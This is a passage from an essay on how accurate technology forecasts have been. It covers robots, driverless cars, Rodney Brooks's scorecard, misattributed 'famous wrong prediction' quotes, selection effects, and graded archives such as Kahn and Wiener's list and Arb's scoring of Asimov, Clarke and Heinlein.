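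The machines that succeeded mostly avoided having to find and recognise objects. A dishwasher's owner puts the plates in a rack, and Unimate could work without sight because each casting was in the same place as the last. A humanoid servant was supposed to work in a home that nobody had rearranged for it, so it would have had to find and recognise the plates itself.

Moravec was not a cautious forecaster, even though he knew about the paradox. In his 1991 paper *The Universal Robot*, he compared the best computer-controlled robots to simple invertebrates. He thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make possible reptile-like machines that would act for us in the physical world as "literal-minded slaves". Computers have since become far more than a thousand times as powerful, but nobody can buy a general household robot, so lack of computing power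 was evidently not the only obstacle.

### From guided roads to driverless taxis

People have been making dated promises about cars for longer than about robot housemaids. Futurama, which the stage designer Norman Bel Geddes created for General Motors, carried 552 visitors at a time over a model of what America would look like in 1960, according to The Public Domain Review's *To New Horizons (1940)*. The model's highways had up to seven lanes for traffic at different speeds. It was a good forecast of roads, since Congress funded a national motorway network in 1956, although most of the network was unfinished in 1960.

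Sources disagree about how automatic Futurama's cars were. American Scientist's *The Road Ahead* says they "essentially drove themselves", and the Computer History Museum describes motorists switching on the automatic system and relaxing until their exit. But Science Serving Society transcribes what appears to be the narration of General Motors' own film, in which radio control keeps the cars a safe distance apart and curved lane edges "assist the driver". That is closer to the cruise control and lane-keeping of an ordinary modern car. Bel Geddes went further in his 1940 book *Magic Motorways*. According to the University of Texas at Austin's archive note *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956*, reviewers concentrated on his automated highways, on which cars would in effect drive themselves across the country in 24 hours. Later writers may have read the book's ideas back into the exhibit.

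General Motors did not commit itself to the date either. The Wilson Center quotes the company's president, William Knudsen, as saying that the exhibit would show what traffic on future highways "may conceivably be like", a forecast so hedged that it could hardly turn out wrong.

The company's later visions were more specific. General Motors' *In the past, the future was amazing* (2025) describes a 1956 company film that looked twenty years ahead, when families would take their hands off the wheel of a turbine-powered car and let an electronic strip in the road guide it. A 1958 article, reprinted in Technica Curiosa's *Electronic Highway of the Future* (2017), told drivers that they would push a button marked "Electronic Drive" and then read or catch up on office work for the next several hundred miles. By 1961, General Motors and RCA had demonstrated one type of automatic road. A newspaper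 comic strip from that year, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Closer Than We Think! Magic Beam Highway (1961)*, explained how it worked. Strips and loops in the pavement carried electric impulses, which a control box on the car picked up and used to regulate steering, speed and braking.

Like the designers of the dishwasher rack, these engineers changed the surroundings so that the machine would not have to see. This was a sensible response to the difficulty of perception, but unlike a dishwasher, an equipped road was of little use until many cars could follow it, and those cars needed the road for their equipment to be useful. The driverless cars that eventually came use the opposite design. They carry cameras and other sensors and find their own way along ordinary streets. Technica Curiosa remarks that the most important equipment in the road may turn out to be the white paint that marks the lanes.

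A second round of promises came after sensors and machine learning had improved. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none had come true, and some were seven years overdue.

Yet people in several American cities now ride in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, ran services in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Brooks cites estimates for that August that total about 1,800 cars, including 800 in San Francisco. Waymo planned to expand from five cities to ten in 2026. In the middle of that year Brooks expected it to succeed, although it had cut back its freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service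 in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. General Motors had been interested in driverless cars for more than eighty years, but it closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024.

These cars still depend on people. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They encountered more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door a passenger left open.

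Driverless travel arrived nearly half a century after 1976, the year the 1956 film pointed to, and without the film's guided road. The executives of 2017 were wrong mainly about the date. But Brooks recalls that many people at the time took a self-driving car to mean one that a family would own, and they have been offered taxis instead.

### The return of the humanoid

Investors are again putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. Their makers argue that homes suit the human body, so a machine with a similar body could work in them without modification. One chief executive has forecast humanoids in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, or roughly 13 million homes.

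Brooks finds this implausible. His research group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies, mainly to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots. But several of his objections are facts that anyone can check. In January 2026, the companies' plans for robots in customers' homes all involved a person operating the machine remotely, much as the man upstairs did in 1924, and batteries lasted minutes. Factory robots must have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. A lighter robot would do less damage, but it could not support an elderly person getting out of bed.

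Some manufacturers share Brooks's doubts. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of one robotics start-up, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Dogrusoz thought humanoids were the right idea but the technology was not ready. That would make the current promises an error of quantity, but Brooks suspects an error of kind. He expects successful robots to have wheels instead of feet, simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands and sometimes a third arm, and he expects their makers to keep calling them humanoids. If he is right, someone could one day claim that today's forecasts were correct because the robots are still called humanoids.

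### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Others give a year by which something will happen. He also ruled out a few events in his lifetime, which for this purpose ends in 2050.

He thinks the list has held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 thought him gloomy, and some took offence at his prediction that battery-electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. He also predicted that no robot would carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door before 2025, even in a laboratory demonstration, or do so commercially before 2028. By mid-2026 he had seen no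 plausible demonstration.

Brooks singles out the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as something he missed. The rocket had flown 46 times in the eight years before his predictions and had reached a total of 582 launches eight years later, so the running total grew by about 38 per cent a year. He had made no forecast about it and would not have guessed that number. He also admits that he did not foresee large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it by 2018. Both parts came true, since the key paper appeared in 2017 and the public noticed in 2023. But he had not said what the thing would be, so his forecast could not have been wrong about its form.

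Other readers think Brooks grades his own predictions too generously. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering". One example was his refusal to count Waymo as driverless because remote workers sometimes help the cars. Another was his grading of a prediction that nobody would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026. He excluded small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe near children, which was not a condition in the original wording. One reply was that such robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it.

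The complaint about Waymo matters more, because a grade depends on it. Brooks had predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one that did, eight years early, but he did not count the service. His critic first cited Waymo's reports to California, which gave about 10,000 miles between "disengagements". Another user replied that a disengagement is a return to manual control and does not include remote advice. The critic accepted that a car needing help every 10 or 20 minutes would not qualify. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need help, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

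In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his test for the prediction that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, and agreed to count services with remote help. He still expected to be right, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in a single year. The same relaxed test counts against him if it is also applied to his 2032 prediction. His remaining defence would be that Waymo often chooses the pick-up point itself and rarely drops him right at his house.

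His preferred wording protects him even more than his grading does. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 fails only if it happens before then, and is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Such predictions showed that Brooks had a much better sense of speed than the executives, but they are a poor test of whether he can say when something will come. His predictions that something will happen by a certain date can fail if it comes late, and their record is more mixed. He was right that an American rocket would carry people into orbit by 2021, but he expected a second company to do it by 2022, and Boeing managed it only in June 2024. He expected private suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but early that year the only company still flying paused for two years. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and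 in January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic.

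## Famous wrong predictions and how far to trust them

Brooks published his predictions before anyone knew how they would turn out, whereas people who compile famous wrong predictions start with what happened and look for someone who said it wouldn't. Their lists appear in speeches, advertisements and slides, usually to persuade an audience that experts lack vision. Before we treat a quotation from such a list as evidence, we need to check that the person said it and ask what else the compiler could have chosen.

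Some famous wrong predictions are documented, but many are inventions or altered versions of a real remark. Bott (2005), in *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that the journalist Kevin Maney checked about half a dozen well-known lines attributed to technology industry leaders and found only one genuine. *Who said that?*, a slide from the computing association USENIX, lists five such lines, and quotation researchers reject at least three.

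### A market for five computers

Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." Some lists attribute the line to the elder Watson, who ran the company for four decades, and others to his son of the same name, who became its president in 1952. Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace it no further back than *Facts and Fallacies*, a book published in 1981, according to his appeal to blog readers, *Our Daily Bleg*.

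Shapiro quotes IBM's explanation of the line. In April 1953 the younger Watson told shareholders that the company had taken a paper plan for one machine, the IBM 701, to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had received 18. If this is the origin of the line, Watson was describing a sales forecast that had been too low by a factor of 3.6, which is a modest error of quantity. But nobody has traced how the line got from the shareholders' meeting to the 1981 book, so IBM's account is only a plausible guess.

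Even the famous version is not clearly wrong. No company sold electronic computers in 1943, and the sentence uses the present tense "is", so it can be read as being about the market at that time, not in later decades.

### Everything that can be invented

In another popular story, an official of the United States Patent Office resigned because nothing was left to invent. According to Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, a researcher named Eber Jeffery searched for this official in 1940 without success. Jeffery did find an 1843 report in which Henry Ellsworth, then the commissioner of patents, wrote that progress "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was marvelling at how fast the number of patents was growing, and in the same report he named fields in which he expected more. When he resigned in 1845, he gave private affairs as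 his reason.

In a later version, Charles Duell, the commissioner in 1899, declares that "everything that can be invented has been invented". In his actual report for that year, Duell asked Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system. The report also shows that the number of patents rose from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, with an increase of about 3,000 in the last year.

The TRW Corporation used the Duell line in magazine advertisements in 1985. When Sass asked for the source, the company referred him to two books. *Facts and Fallacies*, by Chris Morgan and David Langford, is the book in which Shapiro found the Watson line. It gave no evidence for the Duell remark and did not name the official. *The Experts Speak* (1984) printed the remark as part of Duell's report and cited *Facts and Fallacies*. A reader who found the line in both books might have mistaken them for independent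 sources.

The legend is much older than either book. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found it in an 1883 journal. In that version, one of the office's principal examiners had resigned about forty years earlier to paint portraits, a trade he expected to last as long as human vanity. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, reports that the exact words attributed to Duell appeared in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, but in a joke about a publisher's office.

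### Kelvin and the flying machine

Lord Kelvin, an eminent nineteenth-century physicist, supposedly said in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists this as a misquotation with no known authentic source. The same collection prints a genuine letter of December 1896 in which Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, telling Baden Baden-Powell, who was trying to revive it, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". The University of St Andrews' history of mathematics website prints both quotations one after the other, as if they were equally reliable.

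In the letter, Kelvin was explaining why he would not join a club, and he expressed a lack of faith in the project, which is weaker than calling it physically impossible, as the misquotation does. But the misquotation is only slightly unfair to him, because he told a newspaper interviewer in 1902 that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would ever succeed in practice. The Wright brothers flew the following year, so anyone who wants to show that Kelvin was wrong about aeroplanes can quote the interview.

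Other lines attributed to Kelvin are less reliable. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) quotes him as calling X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen announced them. Kelvin did suspect a hoax when he first heard the news, but by 17 January 1896 he had read Röntgen's paper and written to congratulate him. The same list quotes Kelvin as announcing in 1900 that physics had nothing new to discover. Nobody has found evidence that he said this, and the line seems to paraphrase an 1894 remark by the American physicist Albert Michelson.

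Simon Newcomb's doubts about flight, which Clarke counted as a failure of nerve, are properly documented. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage from an article he published on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight. Newcomb pictured an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second, held up only by its speed. He thought it would drop once the pilot slowed down to land, and that no inventor had a convincing solution even on paper. The Wrights' machine flew at about 45 feet per second through the air, slowly enough to land on skids. Because Newcomb published his reasoning, we can see part of what went wrong with it, which we couldn't do with a one-line quotation.

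Each alteration made the speaker more important or the claim more absolute, presumably because people prefer to repeat the better story. A sales estimate for one model became a forecast for the world market, the examiner became the head of the Patent Office, and a lack of faith became a declaration of impossibility. Lists of unchecked quotations therefore tend to exaggerate how wrong the experts were.

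### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky chose their cases more carefully. Ord presented his in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky presented his in an essay on how little warning people may get before human-level AI arrives. Both argued that leading experts can fail to see that a technology is very close. Ord concluded that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but no reason to "bet our lives against it".

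*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 online reply to both men, examines their cases one by one. It largely agrees with their conclusions but treats the cases as weaker evidence than the men implied, mostly for reasons given in Ord's own footnotes.

Ord wrote that Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that flight was at least fifty years away, two years before achieving it. The evidence is a 1908 speech in Paris, in which Wright recalled saying this to his brother Orville. He may have invented the remark to make the achievement sound more impressive, or unknowingly exaggerated it seven years later. He may also have said it in frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public. Newcomb's article supports Ord's point better because it was published at the time, although it is less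 striking because Newcomb was not building an aeroplane.

The second case is Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, which Clarke had also used. In Ord's account, Rutherford called the idea "moonshine" in 1933, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Ord adds in a footnote that the timing and how much of the problem Szilard had solved are both uncertain. In any case, Szilard had only an idea, and nine years passed before anyone produced a chain reaction.

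According to the same footnote, Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do it. The reply's author thought this made the error less surprising, because the dismissal helped to cause the discovery. A commenter argued instead that the episode shows how unpredictable technology is, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to have that effect. If dismissals regularly provoked discoveries, people would need to worry most about the technologies that experts dismissed most firmly. The reply's author partly conceded, but doubted that dismissals provoke discoveries often enough to outweigh experts' weak tendency to be right.

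Ord also mentions that Rutherford may have foreseen a weapon and tried to hide it. If so, he made no forecasting error, though he still misled the public.

In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. How wrong his forecast was depends on what he meant by "remote possibility". When asked, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and said he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

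If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events he gives a ten per cent chance will happen. Fermi may have been well calibrated, and the chain reaction may have been the one in ten that happened. We cannot tell from a single event, and would need a larger set of his forecasts, chosen without regard to whether they failed. But if he had meant one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the outcome would count against him a hundred times more heavily.

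One commenter thought the number was a distraction. At ten per cent, Fermi still considered a chain reaction very unlikely less than four years before he produced one, so he evidently lacked most of the information he needed. The commenter added that a sound estimate does little good if its wording misleads listeners. The author replied that it helps to know whether experts estimate badly or estimate well but speak vaguely. If they are only vague, we can ask them for numbers, but if their estimates are bad, a number may make matters worse by leading people to rely on a precise but wrong figure.

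Yudkowsky also pointed out that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. This is weaker evidence of bad forecasting, because governments had kept the work secret. Even Harry Truman did not hear of the American project until he became president. The reply originally said that he didn't know about it during his "years" as vice-president, and a commenter pointed out that he held that office for less than three months. It is easy to make small errors like this in historical examples, even when checking other people's.

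Another commenter doubted that the flaws in these cases were worse than those in the average twentieth-century expert prediction. A determined defender can nearly always find a reason not to count a failure, such as that the expert spoke loosely or in private, and today's experts could use the same excuses. This is a good argument for keeping Rutherford and Fermi on the list, since both left their listeners with the wrong idea. It doesn't justify keeping Wright, because we don't know whether he made the prediction.

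### Twenty failures out of a thousand

We cannot learn how often experts fail from a list of their failures, even if every failure is perfectly documented. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 forecasts, of which 500 failed, and a collector publishes the 20 strangest failures in a book. Every forecast in the book failed, compared with half of those in the archive. If only 20 of the 1,000 had failed, the collector could still have published a book of 20 failures.

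| | Half the forecasts fail | One in fifty fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the archive | 500 | 20 |
| Failures among the collector's 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Failures expected among 20 taken at random | 10 | 0.4 |

The strangest 20 of 500 failures should be a little stranger than a complete set of 20, but a reader who had never seen the archives could hardly tell which one a book came from. Twenty forecasts drawn at random from the archive would usually show which archive it was. A sample from the first would include between 6 and 14 failures about 96% of the time, while a sample from the second would include none about two-thirds of the time. Researchers who want a failure rate therefore collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

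The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let E be the evidence that someone who went looking for striking failures found four. By Bayes' rule, E changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if the first is true) / P(E if the second is true)

The 2020 reply compares two hypotheses: that experts' technology forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, and that they are right 1 per cent of the time. Experts have made so many forecasts that a determined searcher would probably find four bad failures under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and finding those failures barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses.

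The four cases can still show that an expert's confident dismissal does not guarantee safety. One genuine case is enough for that, and much of Ord's argument needs nothing more. As Rabi's remark about pneumonia implies, we have reason to prepare for a technology that could kill us even when the experts are probably right to dismiss it.

A commenter defended small samples with the example of a packet of jelly babies. Someone with no sense of how heavy a gram is can learn a lot about the weight of the sweets by weighing one. The example works because the person takes the sweet at random. If they picked out the most misshapen one, they would learn only that such a sweet could exist.

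Hand-picked cases are more informative when there are few to pick from. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances at the research group AI Impacts, made this point in another comment. If history contains only 100 important technologies, and both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies did so, however anyone chose the examples. The true share could be far higher. The 2 per cent minimum depends on how many technologies we count as important, and on whether we count surprises that governments created through secrecy.

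Selection can also make forecasters look better than they were. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, quoted in the reply, observed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. A second collector could take the 20 most impressive successes from the first archive, leave out its 500 failures and publish a book about visionaries. Clarke did something similar on a small scale when he praised Roger Bacon for foreseeing flight but ignored the flapping wings in Bacon's prediction.

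If enough people guess about the future, someone will look like a visionary by luck alone. Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. Each person has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right, so we should expect about one perfect score. Someone who read only about that person would be impressed, but that person's chance of getting an eleventh question right would still be one half.

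## Archives of predictions graded after the fact

Researchers can avoid hand-picking examples by taking every technology forecast from a source, such as a book or one writer's essays, and asking judges how each turned out. Since the 1970s, researchers have graded several such archives and reported hit rates from 3 per cent to about 80 per cent. The forecasters differed in skill, but the judges also followed very different rules.

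*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. People with general technical expertise were at most slightly more accurate than others, and specialists had no advantage in their own subjects. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, although in the lists of famous quotations the predictions of no change are always wrong.

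### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

The best-known archive is a list in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. The N.Z. Press Association's *Year 2000*, a newspaper report of August 1967, picked out a pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

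Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the whole list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains the method. Eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities rated each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that had materialised.
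2. "Okay": a good prediction that had materialised.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in, what were they thinking?

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power generation.

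Averaging the judges' ratings made the test harsher than it looks. Suppose five judges gave an innovation a 2 because they thought it had arrived, and three gave it a 3. The average is (5 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 8, or about 2.4, so the forecast fails although most of the panel thought it had come true. Each "Not Yet" has to be offset by another judge's "Bingo", a rating meant for predictions that were remarkable as well as correct. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. The judges disagreed a great deal about how many forecasts had come true.

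Muehlhauser was studying old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far ahead it could sensibly plan. He thought Albright's grades were reasonable and did not redo them, so the figure of 45 per cent still rests on one panel. He also asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 would arrive, they were far too confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy is usually much smaller for untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

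Muehlhauser rejects a possible reading of Kahn and Wiener, in which they meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a good chance, perhaps between 65 and 90 per cent each. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 5 / (5 + 1), or 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was likelier than that, they must have expected at least 83 of the 100 to arrive.

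This relies heavily on a casual phrase, and Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But even on the milder reading, their forecasts were too optimistic. If they gave 90 innovations a 65 per cent chance each, they should have expected about 59 of those alone to arrive, and the panel counted only about 45 from the whole list as correct.

### How late is too late

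Kahn and Wiener set a single deadline, so an innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as much as one that arrived in 1999. Many forecasts instead give the year something will happen, and a judge has to decide how large an error to allow.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon. A 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The study grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those that looked further.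 The longer-range forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them wider windows, with twelve years for a twenty-year forecast and three years for a five-year one.

This rule counts an event that arrives too early as a miss, as well as one that arrives too late, so the 14 per cent doesn't mean that only one long-range forecast in seven came true. A 1990 prediction that a device would appear in 2000 would fail if the device appeared in 1995, although Albright's judges could have judged a prediction that it would appear *by* 2000 correct.

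The firm behind that analysis, now called Bryce Space and Technology, later applied the same rule to forecasts about population, energy, the environment and the economy as well as technology, this time for Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 reports including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Every method produced forecasts that were more accurate than uninformed guesses. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no difference in accuracy between horizons of ten years, eleven to twenty years and more than twenty. Both results could be right if accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off, but the two studies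 also covered different subjects, which may explain the discrepancy.

The analysts could establish the outcomes of only 435 (57 per cent) of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Forecasts that are easy to check may also be easy to get right. For example, one forecast the analysts extracted was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000.

They also had to decide what it means for a technology to arrive. Mullins gives the example of the flying car. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace still has not.

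Kott and Perconti, who ran parts of the US Army's research laboratory, took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, among them a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists each chose statements in fields they knew and graded them. A forecast was entirely true if somebody in a developed country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally by 2020, and a partly right forecast earned partial credit. Kott and Perconti deliberately chose this test, which is easier to pass than one requiring armies to have adopted the system, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, even if engineers can already make it. The average score was 0.76.

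By another count, 66 of the 81 statements scored at least 0.5, a hit rate of 81 per cent. Counting only the 59 that scored more than 0.5 lowers the rate to 73 per cent. Kott and Perconti's highest figure, 89 per cent, includes every forecast that pointed to a field of active and promising research. That standard would count forecasts of fusion power made since the 1950s as successes, even though no fusion plant yet supplies electricity.

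Some of the forecasts were very easy. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks had carried laser-guided missiles since the 1980s. Others contradicted each other. The thriller put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another author expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of the two had to be right. Other choices made the test harder. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' conditions and hedges, so the judges graded firmer claims than the forecasters had made. And because the paper appeared in 2018, the judges had to forecast the last two years themselves.

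### Three science-fiction writers and Ray Kurzweil

Kahn was a professional, as were the people who wrote most of the reports in Mullins's archive. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how thoughtful amateurs had done. He believes AI could make this the most important century in human history, and he was answering readers who doubted that anyone can see that far ahead. To avoid picking people famous for being right, he searched for the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then asked a small firm, Arb Research, to grade the predictions in their non-fiction.

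According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb spent about eight weeks collecting roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, searching it for predictions and paying contractors to help score them. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

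| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would read documents and books on a telephone screen. Asimov also predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein's successes were less impressive and included the prediction that nobody would have invented time travel. He predicted in one place that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that we would have conquered it.

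Arb offered a small payment for each correction, and readers found some errors. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this correct, apparently because aeroplanes have autopilots. A reader thought the prediction was wrong, since Heinlein clearly meant central control. Arb's data collector agreed that he meant central control, but changed the grade only to "ambiguous".

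Arb and the reader never settled another case, Heinlein's 1949 claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb took this to mean that ordinary people would be able to buy tickets to other planets, which they can't. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready once somebody was willing to pay for it, which may well have been true.

Another reader doubted that Karnofsky had escaped the selection effect, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have become one of the Big Three. Karnofsky's precaution did keep him from hand-picking successes, but the most popular writers may still have been better forecasters than the rest.

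Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for "prescient, no trend to go off". Heinlein did worse on difficult predictions, as we would expect, with 1 success in 17. But Asimov got 48 per cent of his right, slightly more than his overall rate, and Clarke got 58 per cent. Asimov and Clarke may have been at their best on hard questions, but the graders already knew the outcomes and would probably have found it hard to rate a wrong prediction as "prescient".

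People who grade their own predictions are more tempted to let the known outcomes sway their grades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of predictions about computers, medicine and the merging of people with machines. His admirers often credit him with an accuracy of 86 per cent. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and 12 were "essentially correct", meaning that they were off by a year or two. The 86 per cent includes those 12, and without them the figure is 78 per cent. Kurzweil defends his record in The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, partly by citing smooth exponential trends, such as a doubling of wireless capacity every 30 months since Marconi.

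Outsiders have graded Kurzweil's predictions less generously. Karnofsky cites two projects that assessed the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, 52 per cent were flatly false, and the false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. In 2022 a software engineer with a blog checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had linked to and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

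Kurzweil put his own hit rate at 86 per cent, while other gradings put it at about 50, about 25 and 7 per cent. These figures don't all cover the same predictions, but self-grading probably explains much of the gap between his figure and the others. The drop from his predictions for 2009 to those for 2019 is consistent with what Fye and colleagues found about longer horizons.

The blogger started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists because somebody else had drawn it up. Most of them had made too few clear predictions to score. Of the rest, the best, Patrick Dixon, was right 10 per cent of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 per cent of the time. For contrast, the blogger added some people remembered as good forecasters, but admits that this is a biased way to choose them. One of these, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100 per cent, mostly by taking the cautious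 side of other people's rash bets.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Sample | Horizon | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions of 1890–1940 | Various; graded by 1976 | Under 50%, including those on their way |
| Albright | 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* | 33 years | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with a stated year | Up to 10 years | 38–39% |
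| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with a stated year | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about ground warfare | 20–29 years | 73–81%; average score 0.76 |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts on many subjects | 10 years or more | Better than uninformed guesses |
| Leech | Non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 years or more | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Outside graders, in Karnofsky | Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019 | 10 and 20 years | About 50% and about 25% |
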